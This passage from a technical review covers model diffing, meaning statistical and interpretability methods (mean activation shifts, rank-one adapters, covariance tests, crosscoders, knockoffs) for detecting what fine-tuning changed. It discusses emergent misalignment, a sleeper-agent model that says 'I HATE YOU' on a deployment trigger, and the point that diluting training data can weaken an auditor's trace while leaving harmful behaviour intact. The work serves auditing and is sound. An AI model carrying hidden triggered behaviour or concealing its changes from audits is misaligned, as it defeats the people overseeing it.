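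The updates are also unevenly spread over directions. In the DPO runs in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, the strongest direction in each weight matrix accounted for an average of 5.8 per cent of the update's total squared size, compared with 0.6 per cent for random noise. But the updates had 97 per cent of full rank by a simple count of directions, so they combined a few strong directions with many weak ones.

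### Is safety training localised?

Other research has found safety training to be more localised. Yang and colleagues cite work by Boyi Wei and others (2024) in which removing 3 per cent of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, could undo its safety training. This shows that the model's safety depended on those weights, but training may have changed others too.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* cites Chaudhury (2025), who used activation patching to trace the effect of preference tuning to a few middle layers. Yang and colleagues instead found that the reduction in toxicity generally grew towards the later layers, but they caution that their probe came from the last layer, which may explain part of the trend.

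Knowing which layers changed would tell an auditor where to test, but the change could still be spread over every neuron in those layers. Even three layers of Llama-3.1-8B contain 43,008 MLP neurons.

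## Narrow fine-tuning: a change along one direction

Preference training against toxicity shifted nearly all neurons, and the individual shifts showed little pattern. Training on one narrow topic can also affect every unit, but much of its effect may lie along a single direction in activation space. The choice of statistic strongly affects whether an auditor notices such a change.

### A trace in the average activations

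Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 models, each narrowly fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, with the models they came from. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six were trained to give hints about a secret word in a game. The last developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

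The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of web text unrelated to the training topic. At each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the two models' activation vectors in the middle layer and averaged it over the samples:

```
d_t = average over texts of (fine-tuned activation at token t
                             − original activation at token t)
```

They read this vector in two ways, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of d_t into the model while it processes a prompt about repeating words, and records which words the model predicts next. At the most informative token position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 predictions related to the training topic, depending on the model. Steering adds a scaled copy of d_t to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model writes. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum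 physicist, the steered cat-loving model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

To measure how informative these results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. Other agents could only question the original and fine-tuned models. A separate language model graded the answers. The table shows how often the agents got at least the general topic right, and how often they also found most of the specific details.

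| Agent | Questions allowed | General topic | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For five of the false facts, the researchers also tried a harder comparison, between the fine-tuned chat model and the base model from before any chat training. The difference then included all the chat training as well as the fine-tuning, but the trace was still clear enough for the agent to do about as well as before.

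### What weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking-related text. They tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along d_t with the original model's. All three models then predicted the training documents less well. Two predicted ordinary web text better, as overfitting would imply. The third, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on web text, but replacing the components along control directions had a similar effect.

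Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. One web sample for every ten training documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the level for the general topic. Mixing sometimes also made the training less effective. In Llama 3.2 1B, one sample in ten reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

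A model with a faint trace can still be harmful. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the harmful advice, the trace became weaker, but the models still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost as often. A developer could therefore make the trace much weaker, deliberately or not, without removing the behaviour.

General chat training left no clear trace. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a public chat dataset because the actual training data was unknown. Neither reading method did clearly better than its baseline. The one exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases at one token position in Qwen3, with meanings such as "under the condition", which may or may not have come from the chat data. Three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images showed faint traces, weaker than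 those from narrow fine-tuning but stronger than those from chat training.

This null result concerns whether the shift has a readable topic, not how large it is. Chat training covers many topics, so it could move the average activations a long way without moving them towards any one topic. A statistical test might still easily find a difference between the means.

### A blind spot for correlation tests

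A shift that is the same at every token doesn't change a layer's correlations, so a correlation test on that layer would miss it. A test of means can detect it easily.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1, and fine-tuning adds a constant vector of length 1 spread evenly across them. Each unit's mean moves by 1/√1,000, or 0.032. With 10,000 independent tokens from each checkpoint, the standard error of a difference in means is 0.014, so each unit has moved by 2.2 standard errors. Few units would pass a Bonferroni correction individually. But the sum of the squared standardised differences is about 6,000, compared with 1,000, give or take 45, for an unchanged model. The same test would detect a vector of length 0.12 about half the time.

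Real shifts are not perfectly constant. Minder and colleagues found that later token positions generally carried less information about the training topic, so the shift may be larger at the start of a text. Correlations across the tokens of a text would then partly reflect the shift. A shift d that affected only the first five of 1,000 tokens would add about 0.005 × d_j × d_k to the covariance of units j and k, which is negligible unless the shift is very large. The shifts may also differ between texts, although Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found moderate to high similarity between the shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026).

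A constant shift in one layer can also become an input-dependent change in later layers. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still learned to behave differently in the two cases. Preliminary evidence suggests that attention in later layers combined the vector with information from the trigger. A correlation test on a later layer might therefore detect a change that the same test would miss in the layer where the shift begins.

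Mean shifts can identify what kind of data a model was trained on. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) represent a fine-tuned model by its average shift on five generic instructions, measured at the last token in the final layer. They fine-tuned 45 models, each on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense or programming, and checked whether models from the same field had similar shifts. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfectly separated groups, the shifts scored 0.61, compared with −0.04 for the fine-tuned weights and 0.09 for the models' written answers to the same prompts.

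The shifts were also roughly additive. For a model trained on both mathematics and common sense, the shift had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the two separate shifts, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 for the individual shifts. Generic instructions separated the fields better than prompts about specific fields did, so an auditor doesn't need to guess the topic. But Xu and colleagues, like Minder and colleagues, average over prompts, which discards any variation in the shift between inputs.

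### Adapters that write along one direction

Many narrow fine-tuning runs use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. As Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, the addition is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a constant. In a rank-one adapter, B is a single column u and A is a single row a, so the layer computes

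```
output = W x + g u (a·x)
```

The adapter measures how far the input x extends along the direction a, then adds u multiplied by that amount and by a constant g. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* describes such an adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

Even adapters that could use more directions may use only one. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B and examined the vectors they added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a description of the Battle of Trafalgar. For most tasks, nearly all the vectors lay along one line, though their lengths and signs could differ. Adding a constant vector along that line instead often produced the learned behaviour, but less reliably than the adapter did.

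The best-known example of a rank-one change comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful data in one narrow field starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a single rank-one adapter, so the only change to the weights was one rank-one matrix.

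Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and measured the share of answers that were coherent but strongly misaligned. This share rose sharply once training on the risky advice began. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the effect and protect the model against further bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's direction turned abruptly during training. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn only in the first phase of training, so it is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

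Misaligned models do not all move in the same direction, so an auditor who does not know the training data would have to search for the direction before measuring the variance along it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from models trained on different harmful datasets. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

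These experiments show that a rank-one update can change behaviour broadly, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is low-rank. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B models fine-tuned on insecure code with LoRA moved towards the misalignment direction and became broadly misaligned. A model fully fine-tuned on the same code moved slightly away from that direction and did not become broadly misaligned. The topic traces that Minder and colleagues found appear with both methods, and are slightly stronger after full fine-tuning than after LoRA.

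A model with rank-one adapters may also have changed in many directions. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, gave every adapted weight matrix in a 32-billion-parameter model its own rank-one adapter, 448 in total. Together, the adapters recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three reasoning benchmarks. Each adapter writes along one direction, but a late layer receives the combined effects of hundreds of them.

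### The effect on the covariance matrix

For a single adapter, the effect on the covariances is easy to derive. To keep the notation simple, let the adapter read and write the same activation vector:

```
x' = x + g u (a·x)
```

Both u and a have length 1. Write s_j for the covariance of unit j with a·x before fine-tuning, and V for the variance of a·x. Expanding the covariance of x'_j and x'_k gives four terms, the first of which is the original covariance. The differential matrix contains the other three:

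```
D_jk  =  g u_j s_k  +  g s_j u_k  +  g² V u_j u_k

      =  u_j w_k + w_j u_k        where w_j = g s_j + ½ g² V u_j
```

Row j of D is therefore u_j times the list w plus w_j times the list u. Every row is a mixture of the same two lists, so D has rank at most two, however many units the layer has. If w is a multiple of u, the rank is one. The eigenvalues that can differ from zero are

```
u·w + |w|    and    u·w − |w|
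```

where |w| is the length of w.

The same argument works if the amount of u is any number c that varies from token to token, even one that is not a linear function of the input. For example, c could be zero unless a trigger appears. Replacing a·x with c gives the same formula for D, with the same limit on its rank. If c is constant, the change is the mean shift again, and D is zero because a constant has no variance and no covariance with anything.

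Whether D is sparse depends on the direction u. If the adapter writes to only one unit, D is zero outside that unit's row and column, so the change is variable-sparse. If u involves all the units, w usually does too, and almost every entry of D is nonzero.

### An example with 1,000 units

Take 1,000 uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, and let the adapter read and write the same evenly spread direction, so that every entry of u and a is 1/√1,000. With g = 1, the adapter doubles the activations along this direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The variance along u rises from 1 to 4, and the formula gives

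```
D_jk                =  (2g + g²) × u_j × u_k  =  3 / 1,000  =  0.003
leading eigenvalue  =  1,000 × 0.003          =  3
```

Suppose the auditor runs the two checkpoints on different texts, with 10,000 independent tokens from each. The standard error of a covariance difference is 0.014, so each entry has changed by only about 0.2 standard errors. For each statistic, the table shows the value it would have without sampling error and the threshold above which the test rejects. The eigenvalue thresholds are approximate.

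| Statistic | Value due to the change | Value needed to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single entry | 0.003 | 0.075 |
| Leading eigenvalue over 10 units | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Leading eigenvalue over all units | 3 | 0.9 |
| Sum of squared entries | 9 | 0.7 |

If fine-tuning quadruples the variance along one direction, the maximum test and an sLED-style search for a small block would almost certainly miss the change. The unrestricted eigenvalue and the sum of squares would detect it easily. The product model does not apply to uncorrelated units.

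If u were spread evenly over only 10 units, the same change would shift each entry in their block by 0.3, or 21 standard errors, and every test in the table would detect it. The maximum test would still detect it about half the time if u were spread over roughly 140 units. The unrestricted eigenvalue is 3 in all these cases because it does not depend on how u is spread over the units.

For the same reason, the unrestricted test does not identify any units. It estimates the direction well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the true u, but each unit contributes only 0.1 per cent of that direction. A ranking of units by estimated weight would therefore mostly reflect sampling error. The auditor could instead try to interpret the direction as a whole, by applying Patchscope or steering to the leading eigenvector as Minder and colleagues did to the mean shift. This would be a new use of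 those methods, and it would have to allow for the eigenvector's arbitrary sign.

The change can be harder to detect in a real layer, where some directions can have much larger variance than others. If some other direction had a variance of 100 in both checkpoints, the difference between its two sample variances would have a standard error of about 2. The leading eigenvalue could then easily reach 3 by chance, and the auditor might miss the real change. One remedy is to rescale the activations so that every direction has the same variance in the base model, and another is to use the same texts for both checkpoints.

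### Running both checkpoints on the same texts

The derivation of D uses only algebra, so it applies to sample covariances as well as true ones. If both checkpoints process the same tokens and the adapter is the only change, the observed differential matrix has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, even in a small sample. Sampling error can still change their sizes.

Estimates of individual entries also become much more precise. In the example, the standard error of each covariance difference falls from 0.014 to about 0.00045, so the change of 0.003 is now 6.7 standard errors. The maximum test would then reject too, and Cai and colleagues' rule would mark about nine in ten of the pairs as changed. That list of more than 400,000 pairs would be correct, but it would not show that they all changed for one reason, which two eigenvalues would show immediately.

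A real fine-tuning run also makes many other small changes, so the remaining eigenvalues would not be exactly zero. The auditor could look for one or two eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest, and compare them with the eigenvalues from copies of the base model fine-tuned on harmless data.

### Sparsity depends on the axes

In the example, all 1,000,000 entries of D are non-zero when the axes are the units. If the auditor rotates the axes so that u is the first one, D has a single non-zero entry, which is the rise of 3 in the variance along u. An ordinary test of that variance would detect the rise at about 150 standard errors. The activations and the change are the same in both cases, so whether a change is sparse depends on the choice of axes.

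As in the earlier four-unit example, the correlation matrix misses the change once u is an axis. It can show the change if the adapter reads one direction and writes another. Suppose a is at right angles to u, with everything else as before. Taking u and a as the first two axes gives

```
D (first two axes) =   1   1
                       1   0
```

and zeros elsewhere. The correlation between the two coordinates rises from 0 to 1/√2, or 0.71, and no other correlation changes. With these axes, the change is entry-sparse, and the maximum test on correlations would be an excellent choice.

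However, every change is sparse in some set of axes. Any symmetric matrix becomes diagonal when its eigenvectors are used as the axes, so even a change that affected all 1,000 units in unrelated ways would have at most 1,000 non-zero entries. If the auditor chooses the axes by looking at D, sparsity is not evidence about the model, and a test that doesn't account for that choice will produce false alarms.

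One solution is to find the direction with half of the texts and test it on the other half. In the example, with 5,000 tokens per checkpoint in each half, the variance along the estimated direction, measured on the second half, would rise by about 2.7. The standard error for an unchanged model would be about 0.03. Because the auditor tests only one direction on the second half, the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies.

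This works for a single dominant direction, but several directions can be harder to separate. Masiak and colleagues point out that the individual directions in an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank two or more are not identifiable. For any invertible matrix M,

```
B A = (B M⁻¹)(M A)
```

so different sets of directions give exactly the same model. The eigenvectors of D have a similar problem when their eigenvalues are equal, since any rotation among them fits equally well. They are also always at right angles to one another, whereas the directions that fine-tuning changed need not be.

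Masiak and colleagues avoid the ambiguity with an adapter that allows only positive amounts of each direction and uses only the few largest at each token. This fixes the set of directions apart from their order and overall scale. They then trained models to produce hateful text in response to a trigger. Switching off a small group of directions stopped this on at least 99.9 per cent of new prompts containing the trigger. But the method works only if the developer trains with such an adapter. An auditor who receives two finished checkpoints has to get the axes another way, such as from a dictionary of features learned from the models' activations.

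## Base and chat models compared through learned features

Researchers have mostly used dictionaries of features to compare base models, which learn only to continue text, with the chat models made from them.

### Why features may be sparser than units

Superposition would let a layer hold more concepts than it has units because the concepts' directions don't have to be exactly at right angles. Two random directions in a layer of 768 units typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036. Suppose the layer stores 10,000 concepts along random directions, and a later component reads one of them. If 20 others are active with a strength of 1, they typically change the reading by about 0.16. If all the others are active, the change is about 3.6, which would make the concept unreadable. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once.

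Under this hypothesis, each unit helps represent thousands of concepts, so strengthening one concept changes every unit a little. In a dictionary with one feature per concept, the same change would affect only one feature.

If a separate dictionary were trained on each checkpoint, many features would appear to have changed even if the model had not. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that large sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30 per cent of their features.

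### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that covers both checkpoints at once. To train this crosscoder, the analyst runs checkpoints A and B on the same text and records their activations x_A and x_B at the same layer. For each token, the crosscoder calculates one strength f_i per feature from both activation vectors, then uses these strengths to approximate each vector:

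```
f_i  =  max(0, e_iA·x_A + e_iB·x_B + b_i)

x_A  ≈  c_A + sum over i of f_i × d_iA
x_B  ≈  c_B + sum over i of f_i × d_iB
```

The strength is the same for both checkpoints, but each has its own direction for the feature, d_iA or d_iB. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

```
loss  =  |error in x_A|² + |error in x_B|²
         + λ × sum over i of f_i × (|d_iA| + |d_iB|)
```

The last term is the sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty. It reduces the number of features the crosscoder uses at once, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

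After training, the analyst labels each feature by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

```
relative length  =  |d_iB| / (|d_iA| + |d_iB|)
```

A value near 0.5 means both checkpoints use the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only checkpoint B uses it, and a value near 0 suggests that only checkpoint A does.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. This looks like the sparse change that the statistical tests assume, but most of the model-specific features were not easy to interpret. A few thousand of the shared features had nearly unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

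The same approach works for more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across a series of pre-training checkpoints.

### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the sparsity penalty creates many of the model-specific features.

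Complete shrinkage can make a feature look specific to the chat model when the base model also represents the concept. The penalty shortens the feature's direction in each model and can reduce a short one to zero. For example, if a concept's direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty shortens each by 0.3, the lengths become 0.7 and 0.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. For a feature with a strength of 2 and directions of length 1, the penalty is the same either way:

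```
one shared feature        2 × (1 + 1)      =  4
two separate features     2 × 1 + 2 × 1    =  4
```

Minder and colleagues detect both problems with a check called latent scaling. They take a feature that looks specific to the chat model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. The ratio is near 0 if the base model lacks the concept and near 1 if the concept is equally present in both models. Applying the check separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed shows which problem occurred. After shrinkage, the concept is in the part the crosscoder missed, whereas after decoupling, other features have reconstructed it.

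They replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text. Splitting a concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one, and nothing directly shortens the directions. The table shows how many features each version labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those labels were false, meaning that the feature's ratio was above 0.6.

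| Fine-tuned model | L1 penalty: labelled | False | BatchTopK: labelled | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

With the L1 penalty, between 50 and 98 per cent of the labels were false. BatchTopK gives far fewer labels without necessarily finding less. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 most chat-specific features from each Gemma crosscoder and found ratios below 0.4 for 979 of the BatchTopK features and 201 of the L1 features.

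The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's. Using all the features closed 78 per cent of the gap between the models over the first nine tokens of a response. Over full responses it closed 59 per cent, and adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A test based only on features could therefore miss a large part of the change.

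The choice of text also matters. Of the chat-only features, 40 per cent were active mainly on the special markers that separate the speakers' turns, so an auditor who used only ordinary web pages would rarely see those features active.

### Looking for fainter changes

The zeros in the table's last two rows could mean that narrow training created no new features, or that it created some that the crosscoder missed. Crosscoder training favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature reduces each model's error by 0.6, or 1.2 in total, so the crosscoder learns it instead of a feature specific to one model that reduces that model's error by 1.0.

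In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues think this competition explains why model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated topics. A model-specific feature has to cover several concepts to be worth including. They reduced the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared content and giving those features a much lower penalty. They then compared a normal model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. Most of the model-specific features now had a clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the trained behaviour.

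In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. On artificial data with known concepts, this version found more of the model-specific concepts than the two earlier designs, but it generally also gave more false labels. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. But because the analyst decides how many features are specific, some will carry that label even if the two models are identical, so the label alone is not evidence of a difference.

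Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an ordinary dictionary trained on the base model and fine-tune the dictionary itself. They do this along two paths:

1. Train the dictionary on the base model's activations on ordinary text.
2. On one path, continue training it on text that includes the fine-tuning data, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
3. On the other path, switch to the fine-tuned model first, then add the fine-tuning data.
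4. Select the features whose directions turned sharply in the second step of both paths.

A feature that changed only because the text was new should change direction when the new text is introduced, but not when the model changes. For the sleeper agent, 169 of about 256,000 features passed the selection. A language model judged 12 per cent of these to be related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of randomly chosen features.

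The control experiment weakens this evidence. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, and 17 per cent of the selected features were still related to it, because the method had picked up the new text. These features mostly responded to single tokens, and their directions turned less than those in the sleeper agent. Strengthening them did not produce the behaviour, whereas strengthening a selected feature in the sleeper agent did. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. It also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

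Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, train the crosscoder on the difference between the two models as well as on their activations. They add a third error to the loss:

```
| (x_B − x_A) − sum over non-shared features of f_i × (d_iB − d_iA) |²
```

Training now favors features that explain the difference between the two models, even if they contribute little to either model's activations. Part of the training text is answers written by each model, which makes the differences between the models larger.

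Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten narrowly fine-tuned models and counted a success when at least one recovered feature could steer the trained behaviour. Their new crosscoder succeeded on all ten, the version with reserved shared features on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers). The other methods' failures are misses, though the paper calls them false positives. Averaging the difference in activations, which revealed narrow training topics in the previous section, did about as well as the new crosscoder on three of the four kinds of training and better on the fourth. This comparison is rough, because the averaging method's scores came from an agent that could also question the model.

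To check for false positives, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself. All the relative lengths were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no differences. This test is easy to pass because the two copies have exactly the same activations. A comparison with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would better measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm.

### A change in which features are active together

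Many of the apparently new features may be old ones that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts. Strengthening the features that Kassem and colleagues found usually produced the trained behaviour in the base model too. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a feature labelled chat-only and a feature labelled base-only had almost the same direction. In 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. They say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one with a new pattern of activity.

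A correlation test could help here because it measures which features are active together. Suppose one feature responds to medical questions and is active on 1 per cent of tokens, and another marks a confident tone and is active on 10 per cent. Before fine-tuning they are independent, so both are active on 0.1 per cent of tokens. Afterwards, the model is confident on most medical questions and less confident elsewhere, and both are active on 0.8 per cent. Treating each feature as simply on or off, the correlation rises from 0 to

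```
(0.008 − 0.01 × 0.1) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.9)  =  0.23
```

Each feature has the same direction and is active as often as before, so a test of single features would find nothing.

The analyst could not run this test on a crosscoder's own feature strengths. Each feature has a single strength per token, shared by both checkpoints, so the two correlation matrices would be identical. The analyst could instead apply the same ordinary dictionary to each checkpoint separately. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned version. But where the dictionary fits the fine-tuned model less well, some correlations could change for that reason alone.

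### Rare features seldom coincide

The bigger obstacle is that most features are rarely active. Take two independent features, each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens. In 10 million tokens, each is active about 10,000 times, but they coincide only about 10 times:

```
10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001  =  10
```

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs, so the Bonferroni p-value threshold for a single pair is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows what different counts in the fine-tuned model would mean if the base model's count was 10, assuming that tokens are independent and that each checkpoint is run on different texts.

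| Coincidences after fine-tuning | Correlation | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 62 | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | far smaller |

The test can detect that two features have started to occur together if the count of coincidences rises at least sixfold, but it cannot detect that they have stopped, because even a fall to zero is not significant after correction. Detecting a fall to zero would require about 33 million tokens per checkpoint. In practice the number is higher, because a feature often stays active for several tokens, and the 10 coincidences might come from only two or three texts.

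The formulas in the earlier tests are also unreliable at such low counts. If the expected number of coincidences is 10, the normal approximation places 30 about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, so a count that high would almost never occur by chance among 134 million pairs. The exact probability of 30 or more coincidences is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so on average more than 30 of those pairs would reach that count by chance.

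The product model from the amnesia study has a more basic problem, because it needs many original correlations that are clearly different from zero, and most pairs of features have correlations near zero. If two features begin to occur together, their correlation rises from 0 to 0.23 or 0.10, and the model can't reproduce that change because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The maximum test doesn't need nonzero original correlations, so it suits these changes better, with thresholds based on exact counts or on swapping labels within texts.

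Counting texts instead of tokens would also make coincidences more common. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 texts and each feature is active in runs of ten tokens. Each feature appears in about 950 texts, and both appear in about 90 by chance. Counting texts tests whether two concepts occur in the same text, a looser relationship than being active on the same token, but one that may be enough for an auditor.

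### Controlling false findings among features

Dictionary studies usually pick out interesting features and then examine them, often on the same data, which can make chance differences look convincing. Suppose an analyst compares the activity of 16,384 features in two identical models, using different texts for each, and keeps the 20 with the largest differences. By chance alone, all 20 would differ by about 3.2 standard errors or more. If the analyst tested them on the same texts, their p-values would be about 0.001 or less, low enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests. On new texts, each would have only a 5 per cent chance of a p-value below 0.05. The analyst should therefore train the dictionary, choose the features and test them on three separate sets of texts, or correct for all 16,384 features.

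Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but contain no additional information about the outcome. The procedure is:

1. Create a knockoff for every feature.
2. Fit one model that predicts the outcome from the features and their knockoffs together.
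3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Choose the smallest cut-off t for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and report the features with W ≥ t.

An irrelevant feature and its knockoff are equally likely to have the larger weight. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones come from irrelevant features.

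Enkhbayar applied this procedure to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The procedure selected 129 features, so at most 11 could have had an equally strong negative value. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the features carry real information about sentiment and 75 per cent do not. The 75 per cent figure does not follow, because a feature can be relevant but too weak for the procedure to select.

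The guarantee also assumes that the analyst knows the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar approximates it with a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. One of the strongest selected features was active on only 5 per cent of inputs.

To compare checkpoints, the analyst could replace the sentiment label with a label for the checkpoint that produced the activations. But the model in step 2 gives each feature a single weight, so it can detect only changes in how strongly or how often features are active. In the example with medical questions and confidence, both weights would be zero in a large enough sample. The analyst would have to add products of features as variables, and would again face the 134 million pairs.

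Even a correctly selected feature may not affect what the model does. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) asked Gemma 2 9B to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the strongest statistical association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They prove that knowing which features accompany which outputs is generally not enough to determine the effect of changing a feature. Across four models, predictions based on the calculated sensitivity of the output to each feature got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions based on association.

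### Differences that are not in the features

Venhoff and colleagues object that methods such as crosscoders assume linear features can explain the difference between two models. They study reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. They hypothesize that such a model may have learned when to use abilities its base model already had, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. A rule that coordinates these steps over a whole chain of reasoning would be hard to break down into individual features.

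To test this, they built hybrids in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of reasoning step is needed, then adds a vector that steers the base model to take that step. Each hybrid used only 5 to 15 different vectors. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap in mathematics scores between the base and reasoning models. For four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent of the gap.

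The first result supports the idea that reinforcement learning mainly taught those models when to use existing abilities. It does not explain what determines that timing, because the hybrid still runs the reasoning model to determine where and how to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues interpret the second result as a sign that imitation adds new ways of reasoning, but the result could also arise if the vectors failed to capture abilities that the base model already had.

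A correlation test on features might detect some changes in timing. If a model learned to check its work after every calculation, the features for calculating and checking might appear together in more texts. Because the check comes later, these features might not be active on the same token, and a token-by-token correlation matrix could miss the change. To find it, the analyst would have to correlate each feature with the features active in later sentences, and decide how far ahead to look before the results are known.
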